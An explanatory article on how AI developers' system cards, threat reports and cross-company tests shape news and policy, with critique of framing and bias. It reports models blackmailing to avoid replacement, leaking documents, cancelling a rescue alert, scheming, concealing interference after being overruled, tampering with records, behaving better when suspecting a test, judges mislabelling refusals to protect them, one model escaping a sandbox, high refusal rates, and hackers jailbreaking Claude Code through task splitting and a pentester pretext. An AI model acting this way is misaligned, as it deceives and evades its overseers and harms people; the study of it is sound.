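# How AI companies' safety publications shape news and policy about rival developers, and the criticism of that influence

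## What do AI companies publish about safety, and how do competitors come into it?

In safety publications, AI companies report on risks, tests, misuse and safeguards for their own or other companies' models. Safeguards are the training, filters and account controls meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Most of the influential publications come from frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. In the United States these include Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it) and Google (Gemini). In China they include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai. Developers see how people use their models and can test versions they never release, so journalists and officials have few other sources for this information. Developers also have products to sell, and their safety publications often describe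 their rivals.

### What the companies publish

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model, describing its capabilities, risks and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, runs to more than 200 pages and covers subjects including biological weapons, hacking and the model's possible welfare. OpenAI described its card for the GPT-5.6 models as an account of its work to understand and reduce their risks before release. Company staff write these cards, which do include unfavorable findings. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior (behavior the developer did not want) from "very low" to "low".

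Two other documents are closely related to the card, the risk report and the safety framework. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, argues claim by claim that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. California's transparency law for frontier developers now makes some of this reporting mandatory.

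A threat report is a developer's account of how people tried to misuse or copy its models. Google and OpenAI have both published on such activity. Anthropic has a dedicated team for this work. According to the company's *Threat Intelligence* page, investigators look for suspicious accounts, work out who is behind them "where the evidence allows", and ban them. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes cases ranging from Russian espionage to a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warned that they "aren't typical misuse", so they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is.

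Developers also test rivals' models alongside their own. They run the same scenarios on each, usually accessing the rivals' models through an API open to any paying customer, and publish the scores in a research post or a system card.

Chief executives and policy staff write policy essays and letters to legislators, which readers have to judge as arguments. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned in essays, social media posts and speeches to the United Nations that the most advanced American models were dangerous, and called for regulation and independent tests before release. Garance Burke of the Associated Press described the campaign in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

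### Who checks

Developers largely decide how much outside checking their models get. Anthropic ran most of the tests in its September card in-house but also brought in outside testers, including METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own. METR's findings agreed with the company's view that the model posed a low risk of dangerously speeding up AI research. As a condition of access, outside testers must now leave on Anthropic's blocking classifiers, which are filters that stop risky requests or pass them to an older model.

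Anthropic acknowledged that external evaluators, not its own tests, had caught its recent incidents, including one in which Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sealed test environment to read files outside it. That is a good reason to want more external evaluators. Yet *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded developers' policies, gave Anthropic's framework 90% for sharing its results and only 50% for replication, because the company promises to release material but does not require anyone else to repeat the tests.

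Other readers analyze what the companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, compared the dangerous-capability tests of five American and three Chinese developers in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). It credited Anthropic with running its final tests on the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and noted that the company had run no tests for chemical risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews system cards at length as they come out, and headed one part of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) "We Are Being Gaslit Here". Researchers have also begun to measure unannounced changes to developers' safety frameworks (*Silent Revision*, 2026) and to work out what a rigorous outside audit would involve (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026).

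Two government bodies also test AI models, and can run experiments that a blogger cannot. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US, including Chinese ones. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work for Britain.

Threat reports are the hardest to check, because the evidence is in account records that the developer holds. Outside sources sometimes confirm part of a report. For example, Anthropic's September report described a hacking method that used hotel wifi to infect guests' devices, which Microsoft's security researchers had already reported in July. But most claims about who was using Claude are unlikely to be independently confirmed.

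### How rivals appear

AI companies often include rivals' test scores in their safety publications. In its September card, Anthropic compared Claude Fable 5.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a range of ability tests. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of real software engineering problems, Claude scored 81.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol 64.6. GPT-5.6 Sol has a figure in eight of the summary table's 14 rows and the top score in one, the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2. Anthropic took the rival's figures from OpenAI's own publications or from public leaderboards. This protects Anthropic from the charge that it tested a competitor carelessly, but the test conditions could differ. On one test of command-line work, for example, Claude ran inside Anthropic's coding tool and GPT-5.6 Sol inside OpenAI's. Chinese developers also compare their models with rivals'. In the paper on its R1 model that *Nature* published in September 2025,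 DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with that of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

AI companies also test their rivals' models. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an automated tool that puts a model through long invented conversations and scores its behavior. Anthropic reported that its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behavior, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. It called the exercise "very provisional" because it used only 111 scenarios, and it acknowledged that Sonnet 4.5 often raised the possibility that it was being tested, which complicated the comparison. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and steps to counter that problem. Anthropic later handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people across the industry would see its results as "neutral and credible", which suggests the company knew that a ranking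 with its own model on top could look biased. Another such test, one company's evaluation of Zhipu's model GLM-5.3, reached Congress.

AI companies sometimes use threat reports to accuse rivals of misconduct. Anthropic, for example, alleged that Alibaba had covertly used distillation on Claude, in more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is otherwise a common and legitimate technique.

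Finally, companies may cite a rival as the reason for a policy. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the Chinese company's progress made export controls more important. Export controls are government limits on selling or giving access to chips or AI models abroad. That March, OpenAI also cited DeepSeek to argue for policies in a letter to the White House about the government's AI plan.

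### What each company sells

A closed model is one that people can use only through its developer's own service or a partner's. Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money mainly by selling access to closed models. Google's AI business does too, although most of Google's revenue still comes from advertising. Anthropic's strongest models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A token is a word or part of a word.

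An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. OpenAI and Google have released some, but the leading ones are Chinese. They cost far less to use than the best closed models, partly because any company with suitable computers can offer the same model and undercut the others. Most developers use chips from Nvidia, an American company that sells to nearly everybody, directly or through cloud companies, and to Chinese customers as far as US law allows.

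Limits on open-weight models would suit the sellers of closed ones by removing their cheapest competition. Chinese developers would lose foreign users, American businesses that build on Chinese models would pay more, and Nvidia would lose some of the customers who buy chips to run models themselves. There is also a real safety argument for limits. A developer can monitor a closed model and cut off a user, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. In its September threat report, Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities is through programs for trusted users. Anthropic already runs such a program, which an open-weight developer cannot meaningfully do.

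Anthropic and OpenAI gain if chip controls leave Chinese rivals with less computing power for training, whereas Nvidia loses sales. Google is in between, because it designs its own chips and depends less on Nvidia than the other two developers do. Controls on access to models would affect Anthropic little, because it already refuses to serve users in China.

Rules against distillation would protect closed developers' investment in training. Anthropic complains that copying gives a competitor similar abilities for a fraction of the time, computing power and money. If the accusations are right, Chinese developers would lose a shortcut. A loosely written rule could also restrict researchers and small companies that train on a model's outputs for ordinary purposes, and whom it affected would depend largely on who decides which distillation is "illicit". Nvidia has less at stake here than in the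 other two disputes.

The American companies also have a financial interest that does not depend on any particular law, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to want public favor and a say in the terms of their own safety rules, according to ABC News. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company had called for regulation for several years, and an OpenAI spokesperson said that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

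### Framing, subsidy and capture

Critics of these publications rely on three ideas from the social sciences. One is framing, which means stressing some facts, comparisons and remedies over others so that readers see an issue in a certain way, without necessarily saying anything false. The political scientist Robert Entman gave the standard account in 1993. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, criticized framing of this kind when she told the Associated Press that talk of threats to human existence draws attention away from existing harms, such as the use of AI in war.

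An information subsidy is ready-made material that a source gives journalists or officials, so that using the source's account takes them less time and money. The communication scholar Oscar Gandy introduced the term in 1982. A reporter who wanted to compare eight AI models would need money, engineers and several weeks, whereas a system card provides a finished chart on the morning of the release.

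Regulatory capture occurs when officials bend public rules to serve the companies those rules govern. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971 by arguing that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Anyone alleging capture needs evidence that officials gave way and that the public got a worse rule as a result. Showing that a company asked for a rule that would help it is not enough.

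People arguing about safety publications often conflate three questions: whether a claim is true, whether the company has presented it fairly, and whether it benefits the company. One result in Anthropic's September card shows how much the answers can differ. Gray Swan, a security company, tested how easily an attacker could hijack AI agents with instructions hidden in the material they read. It used a benchmark it had built with CAISI, UK AISI and several developers. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases. The rate was 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from any other developer, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

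An outside company produced those figures, which is a good reason to believe them. It is harder to judge whether the comparison is fair, because the models were set up differently. Claude ran with filters that sent 23% of attempts to an older Claude model, while rivals ran as the public would use them, with whatever protections their makers had added, if any. Anthropic disclosed this and reported that attacks succeeded about equally rarely whichever Claude model answered. A news story that gave only the two percentages would be accurate but would leave out the difference in setup, which a careful buyer should know about. The result helps Anthropic sell Claude whether or not the comparison was fair.

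An independent test can show whether a company's claim is true. Judging whether the claim is fair requires knowing what the company left out, and judging who benefits requires knowing who earns or loses money. Evidence that a company profits from a warning is only a reason to check the warning. In *Anthropic Against Itself*, the policy writer Anton Leicht similarly defends Anthropic, arguing that people who sincerely believe AI is dangerous will expect more information to help their case for regulation, so they don't need a plot to spread fear. But he thinks suspicion of the company's motives does damage even when it is wrong. Opponents who know that Anthropic wants certain laws will discount whatever it reports, which gives the company a reason to publish something more alarming next time.

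## What happens when AI companies test each other's models?

Anthropic has run most of the well-known tests that compare rival companies' models for misaligned behavior, and its own models did badly in some of them.

### The blackmail study

In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude 4 that Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed a supervisor in a simulated company to prevent its own shutdown. In June it followed up with *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers.

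Each model played Alex, an AI agent that reads a fictional company's email and can send messages without human approval. The researchers instructed it to serve American interests. It could learn from the emails that the company was adopting a more global outlook, that an executive called Kyle Johnson would replace it that day with a system that shared this outlook, and that Johnson was having an affair. The researchers closed off milder options by writing that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind and that nobody could reach the chief executive or the board. Each model went through the scenario 100 times.

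One variation kept the threat of replacement but removed the conflict over goals. Another removed the threat and gave the model a chance to leak military blueprints to a competitor. In a third, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", the executive was trapped in a server room and the model could cancel the emergency alert that would save him. The table shows how often eight of the 16 models took the harmful action.

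| Model | Blackmail (goal conflict and replacement) | Blackmail (replacement only) | Leaking blueprints | Cancelling the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 96% | 86% | 57% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (Anthropic) | 65% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 95% | 78% | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80% | 0% | 99% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta (xAI) | 80% | 51% | 37% | 85% |
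| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 66% | 73% | 94% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 9% | 0% | 76% | excluded |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 0% | 44% | excluded |

Anthropic excluded models from the last test if they cancelled alerts even without a motive, since they had probably misunderstood the scenario.

Claude Opus 4 tied with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for the highest blackmail rate, and had the highest rate alone when replacement was the only motive. It ranked in the middle on the other two tests. Models from the same company differed about as much as models from different companies, so the study doesn't support a ranking of developers. When the researchers removed both motives, no model blackmailed anyone, and Llama 4 leaked documents once in 100 runs. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. The tests left the models with almost no good options, so a business can't infer much from the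 percentages about how often its own AI agent would behave this way.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal tests on the other's released models, and both published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

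The Claude models did best at following their standing instructions when a user tried to override them, slightly ahead of o3. They scored below o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help. The widest difference was on factual questions without web search, where Claude refused to answer as many as 70%. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more false ones. OpenAI suggested that Claude's refusals needed attention because they made it less useful. But on a second set of questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and both Claude models, so the difference was in how often they guessed.

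OpenAI also tested for scheming, which includes lying, deliberate underperformance and cheating on a task. With Apollo Research, a safety lab, it built 13 simulated jobs and ran each one 100 times per model. In one job, the agent must promise a supervisor that it won't use a powerful tool, then learns that the tool would give a much better result. Overall, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 schemed least, and there was almost no difference between the two companies' models.

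Learn Anthropic's *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a third-party summary, reports that in Anthropic's half of the exercise, OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini behaved worse than the Claude models, particularly in cooperating with harmful requests. VentureBeat also reported o3's lead.

Mutual testing gives each company a reason to be careful, because the other can respond to a slanted result by publishing one of its own. Each company published some results that favored its competitor, which makes the rest more believable, though not enough to call the exercise neutral. OpenAI warned against drawing "sweeping claims" from the results and thought government testers such as CAISI and UK AISI could help by standardizing the methods.

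### Political even-handedness

In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic compared six models using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposite political sides, such as asking for the case for Democratic health policy and the case for Republican health policy. A model counts as even-handed if both replies are similarly detailed, engaged and well supported.

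Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% and xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 94%, GPT-5 with 89% and Llama 4 with 66%. Anthropic also measured how often models refused, where Grok 4 did best with almost no refusals, and how often they acknowledged the opposing view, where Claude Opus 4.1 led with 46%. On that last measure, Anthropic first reported 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, behind Grok 4 and Llama 4, but eleven days later corrected it to 35%, just ahead of both.

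Anthropic's summary described Claude Sonnet 4.5 as more even-handed than GPT-5 and similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, which meant counting a three-point deficit as a tie and a five-point lead as a win. That cutoff may be reasonable, but it also favored Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) nevertheless put Claude "slightly behind" Gemini and Grok, and Fortune (2025) also printed the scores. Fortune explained that a good score mattered commercially because the Trump administration's new procurement rules had made complaints of political bias a business risk.

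### Comparisons in 2026

Older Claude models did much worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the October 2025 Petri comparison. In Anthropic's charts, Claude Opus 3 was one of the two worst models for sycophancy (excessive agreement and praise) and for encouraging users' delusions. In a separate test of seven models, Claude Opus 4.1 was the most likely to report a fictional employer's wrongdoing on its own initiative, which Anthropic considers generally inappropriate for current AI.

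For the January 2026 version, Anthropic ran each model through 181 scenarios twice, once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 conducting the conversation and once with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 performed best, with about equal results. OpenAI's models were the least likely to take drastic steps nobody had asked for. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users by acting without permission and then misdescribing what it had done.

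A follow-up to the blackmail study was more favorable to Claude. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models from six companies, with 20 runs per model in each scenario. In one scenario, an AI agent at a research lab has objected to an experiment and its managers have overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was the only other model to conceal its interference, in one run. Claude models also interfered, in up to 13 of 20 runs for Claude Opus 4.6, but they told the team.

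In another scenario, a company founder asks the agent to alter records of a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.6 in eight and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. The researchers warned that 20 runs can show that a behavior recurs but not which model is worse.

Companies can be less cautious in their system cards. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 "shows more aligned behavior than models from other developers". It also acknowledged that Mythos 5 was slightly behind the earlier Mythos Preview and still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared the card's transparency and verifiability with those of OpenAI's and Google's cards. It did not test the models, so it can't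 confirm that Mythos 5 behaves better than rival models.

### How a tester's choices can tilt the result

Testers usually develop a scenario on a model they know well, rewriting the prompts until it misbehaves. They then give the same prompts to other companies' models, which may have different weaknesses. Anthropic tuned its blackmail scenarios on Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, and did not look for scenarios in which rivals would fail and Claude would not. OpenAI wrote its tests of conflicting instructions by attacking its own models, and developed most of the scheming tasks against its smaller reasoning models. This method tends to make the tester's own models look worse, so Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate may overstate its tendency to blackmail relative to rival models.

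The advantage can later shift to the developer that invented a test, because it also learns what to fix. As Lynch and colleagues noted, Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios. Similarly, Anthropic has trained Claude since early 2024 to discuss politics without revealing a side, which is close to what scores well on its test of political even-handedness. Training a model to behave well is legitimate, but a rival with a different idea of fairness starts at a disadvantage on that test.

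The choice of versions also matters. Companies release models so often that a comparison can be out of date by the time it is published. OpenAI launched GPT-5 between the joint tests and the release of the results, and its report began by promoting GPT-5's improvements, although GPT-5 had not been tested. In the summer 2026 study, six of the 14 models were Claude models, while xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot had one each, so readers could compare versions of Claude but not of xAI's Grok.

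The models in the even-handedness test ran under different settings. Claude had the system prompt, or standing instructions, from Anthropic's own chatbot. Anthropic had recently updated that prompt to ask for political even-handedness. Grok 4 and Llama 4 had their makers' prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had none, and GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning setting. Anthropic disclosed these differences and acknowledged that system prompts can appreciably change the results. The missing prompt could explain part of GPT-5's lower score, although Gemini came first without one.

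Treating every model identically can also mislead. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had to tutor a math student without giving away the answer. OpenAI's models accept an extra layer of instructions from the business using them, but Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI left that layer out of the comparison. With the layer included, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. Leaving it out made the test more equal but understated how well OpenAI's models would do in a real product. Both companies also relaxed some safeguards outside the models so that the joint tests could run. The results therefore describe how the models tend to behave, which may differ from what a customer would see with every filter on.

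A model can also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether the blackmail scenario was real, the model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the scenario was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded the scenario was a test. A model that often recognizes tests may therefore look safer than it is. This could be true of recent Claude models, which, according to Anthropic, say they suspect a test much more often than Gemini 3 Pro does. More realistic scenarios in the January version of Petri cut the rate at which Claude models voiced this suspicion by a median of 47.3%.

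### Which model grades the answers

People can't read thousands of transcripts, so testers use an AI model as the judge, often their own. Claude Sonnet 3.7 classified the transcripts in the blackmail study, with some help from simple text matching, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded even-handedness. According to Learn Anthropic, Claude models also did much of the scoring in Anthropic's half of the joint exercise, and the setup may have disadvantaged OpenAI's models.

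Evidence suggests that AI judges favor their own writing. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that the better a model was at recognizing its own text, the more it tended to overrate that text. This is a good reason to check whether a judge also favors other models from the same developer, though the finding doesn't establish that it does.

Anthropic checked its even-handedness scores by having GPT-5 grade a sample of the answers. GPT-5's individual ratings matched the Claude judge's 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The correlation between the two judges' overall scores was 0.86, but with only six models, one of them far below the rest, that figure could be high even if the judges disagreed about the order of the other five. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the largest disagreement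 was over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite, neutral reply that had not done what the user asked, so Llama 4's very low score depends partly on which model is the judge.

An automated grader can also be unfair without favoring any company if it misreads the style of a rival's model. In one jailbreak test, OpenAI's grader scored the Claude models below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the failures and concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap. The grader recognized blunt refusals but often missed tactful ones, such as a reply that steered a landlord away from illegal discrimination and toward lawful ways to screen tenants. Claude gave more of these tactful refusals. OpenAI published the correction, which helped its competitor.

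Lynch and colleagues showed AI judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example to avoid assisting mass surveillance. The judges only had to label whether the model had complied, and the correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers told the judges that developers would use that label to train future models not to refuse such instructions. Claude Mythos Preview then gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 74.4%, compared with 11.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate on the same transcripts fell to 3.3%.

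Some Claude judges wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to preserve the refusals, which is different from trying to improve Anthropic's ranking. The researchers also chose transcripts about matters that Claude models often treat as morally important, so the experiment can't show that other companies' judges are more reliable in general. Still, a Claude judge might be lenient toward behavior it approves of, and other Claude models are especially likely to behave that way. A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, mostly because the model then declined to give a label.

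One remedy is to use judges from several companies. In the January version of Petri, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each scored every conversation. That makes the January near-tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 more convincing than the narrow Claude win in October.

### The headline figure and the press

The company that runs a test also decides which results readers see first. Anthropic opened its blackmail study with a chart of five models, one each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek, all with blackmail rates of 79% or more. The full chart, much further down, included four models with rates of 15% or less (GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3.5, Qwen3 and Llama 4). Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 was at the top of the short chart, but the selection made the rates look uniformly high when they varied widely. That suited Anthropic, because its model had been in the news for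 blackmail a month earlier.

News coverage changed in the same direction. In a blog post titled *Agentic Misalignment*, the programmer Simon Willison recalled that the May disclosure about Claude had attracted a lot of media attention, and observed that Anthropic was now emphasizing that the problem was not unique to its models. Fortune (2025) named Anthropic alongside its rivals, quoted the researchers' view that the behavior was not "a quirk of any particular company's approach", and included Anthropic's warning that the tests had limited the models' choices. In June VentureBeat reported that leading models had blackmail rates "between 65% and 96%". Anthropic was right that the problem extended well beyond Claude, but that range leaves out five of the 16 models tested, including some widely used ones that rarely or never blackmailed anyone.

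### The criticism of xAI

Researchers also criticize rival companies for not publishing any tests. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a system card (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Shortly before, the Grok chatbot had called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, called the affair "completely irresponsible", according to Futurism. He acknowledged that he worked at a competitor but said "it's not about competition". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the decision not to publish a safety report "reckless", according to All Global News' *OpenAI & Anthropic Researchers Criticize XAI Safety Culture*, a summary of a TechCrunch story. Marks acknowledged problems with the release practices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but said these companies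 at least did some testing and documented it.

Barak and Marks were right that xAI had published no system card, and anyone could confirm this regardless of what their employers stood to gain. Outsiders could not tell whether xAI had also skipped the testing. The company did not answer TechCrunch's request for comment, All Global News reported, but it said it had addressed Grok's public misbehavior by changing the system prompt. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied on social media that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card for Grok 4 in August, about six weeks after the release.

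## How does a company's safety report become a news story?

Under Oscar Gandy's idea of the information subsidy, the material a company hands out should influence both journalists and officials. But Gandy observed in *Toward a Political Economy of Framing* that researchers have applied the idea mainly to the media.

An information subsidy doesn't guarantee coverage. *Information Subsidy and Agenda-Building in Local Television News* examined one Indianapolis station over four weeks in 1987. Producers and editors rejected more than three-quarters of the news releases and similar handouts in the first round of selection, and they kept material from businesses and government least often. A well-known AI company reporting foreign espionage probably has a better chance of coverage than a local business announcing a new branch.

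### How exaggeration gets from press releases into news

The clearest evidence comes from health research, where anyone can compare a press release with the scientific paper behind it. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with 668 news stories. The study counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the scientific paper it described, for example by turning a correlation into a cause or a result in mice into a claim about people. Between 33% and 40% of the releases contained exaggerated claims, depending on the type of claim.

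Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study under the same title, using 348 releases that those universities issued in 2014 and 2015. The table shows, for each study, the share of news stories that exaggerated.

| Type of exaggeration | 2011, release exaggerated | 2011, release did not | 2014–15, release exaggerated | 2014–15, release did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
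| Non-human result applied to people | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |

The link held for the first two types but not for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspected that this was because of their definition of exaggeration, which included sensible advice added by a press officer, such as not eating too much chocolate. Neither study found that exaggerated releases got significantly more coverage, although a Dutch study cited by Bratton and colleagues did.

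These are correlations, and press officers and reporters might independently exaggerate the same tempting finding. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) addressed this problem with a randomized trial of 312 releases from nine press offices. Shortly before publication, the researchers suggested more accurate wording for a random selection of the releases. News headlines based on those releases matched the evidence 56% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. The effect was small partly because many of the other releases were already careful and because press offices could refuse the suggestions. When the researchers instead compared releases by their final wording, the figures were 60% for accurately worded releases and 32% for the rest, but that comparison was not randomized.

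Adams and colleagues also looked at caveats about cause and effect. When a press release included one, 20% of the news stories did too, compared with none when it didn't. Careful releases got about as much coverage as the rest, so fear of losing coverage is a weak reason for a press office to leave out caveats.

All three studies concern press releases about peer-reviewed research. An AI company usually writes both the technical report and the public summary itself, and often nobody else has the data. The studies' method would not detect exaggeration in the technical report.

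### Whom journalists quote about AI

Research on AI coverage has mostly counted sources. The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018) examined eight months of reporting in six British news outlets and found that industry supplied more sources than any other group. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the institute's announcement, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. The institute's follow-up, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, found that academics made up about 17% of sources.

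Later studies are more mixed. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, expected business to dominate coverage in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the US between November 2020 and November 2022. They found that scientists also had a prominent voice and that journalists supplied much of the context themselves. Lüders, Promies and colleagues, in *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, studied 905 articles published in ten German newspapers and magazines between November 2022 and April 2024. Of the 1,247 speakers they counted, 30% came from business, 30% from science and 12% from politics.

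The speakers look less balanced in Lüders and colleagues' breakdown by expertise. Among those with relevant expertise, 41% build AI systems and only 20% study how the systems work. A reporter would need someone from the second group to check a developer's technical claim. These figures are tentative because the coders did not agree closely enough on the categories to support firm conclusions.

The tone of coverage also seems to depend on who is speaking. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analyzed 208 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. The coverage was generally cautious, but more positive when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their own tools. Researchers at Manchester and Groningen likewise found that coverage in leading American, Dutch and Brazilian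 newspapers from 2020 to 2023 was more critical than earlier work had assumed, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*.

Studies of this kind treat enthusiastic coverage as the sign of industry influence, so they are a poor guide to coverage of safety publications. If a reporter repeats a company's warning about its own technology without checking it, coders will classify the article as critical of AI, even though every fact in it came from an AI company. None of these studies separates out stories based on safety publications, and counting quotations can't show who prompted a story or whether its claims are true.

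The AI risks that outlets emphasize also vary with their political leaning. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. In the United States, right-leaning outlets gave most prominence to misuse by malicious actors, while left-leaning outlets gave most attention to social, economic and environmental harm. A report about foreign hackers therefore fits the usual coverage of right-leaning American outlets better than that of left-leaning ones.

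### Anthropic's espionage report

Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* on November 13, 2025, along with a shorter public summary. The company wrote that in mid-September it had detected a group using Claude Code, its tool for programmers, to break into other organizations' networks. It had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which it called GTG-1002. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into "a handful" of them.

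The hackers chose the targets and built a framework around Claude that split each attack into small technical jobs that looked harmless on their own, such as scanning a network or testing a password. They also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing a client's defenses. Claude then used ordinary open-source hacking tools, searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.

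People made the main decisions, such as whether to move from scouting to attacking and what data to take. In one sequence Anthropic described, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

Anthropic estimated from such patterns, and from the speed and volume of requests, that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, but it did not publish the calculation. The figure also depends heavily on what counts as work. If work is measured by the number of operations, an ordinary scanning program that checks thousands of addresses overnight also does nearly all of it. The people in this case picked the victims, designed the system and made the riskiest decisions, which count for little in a percentage based on activity.

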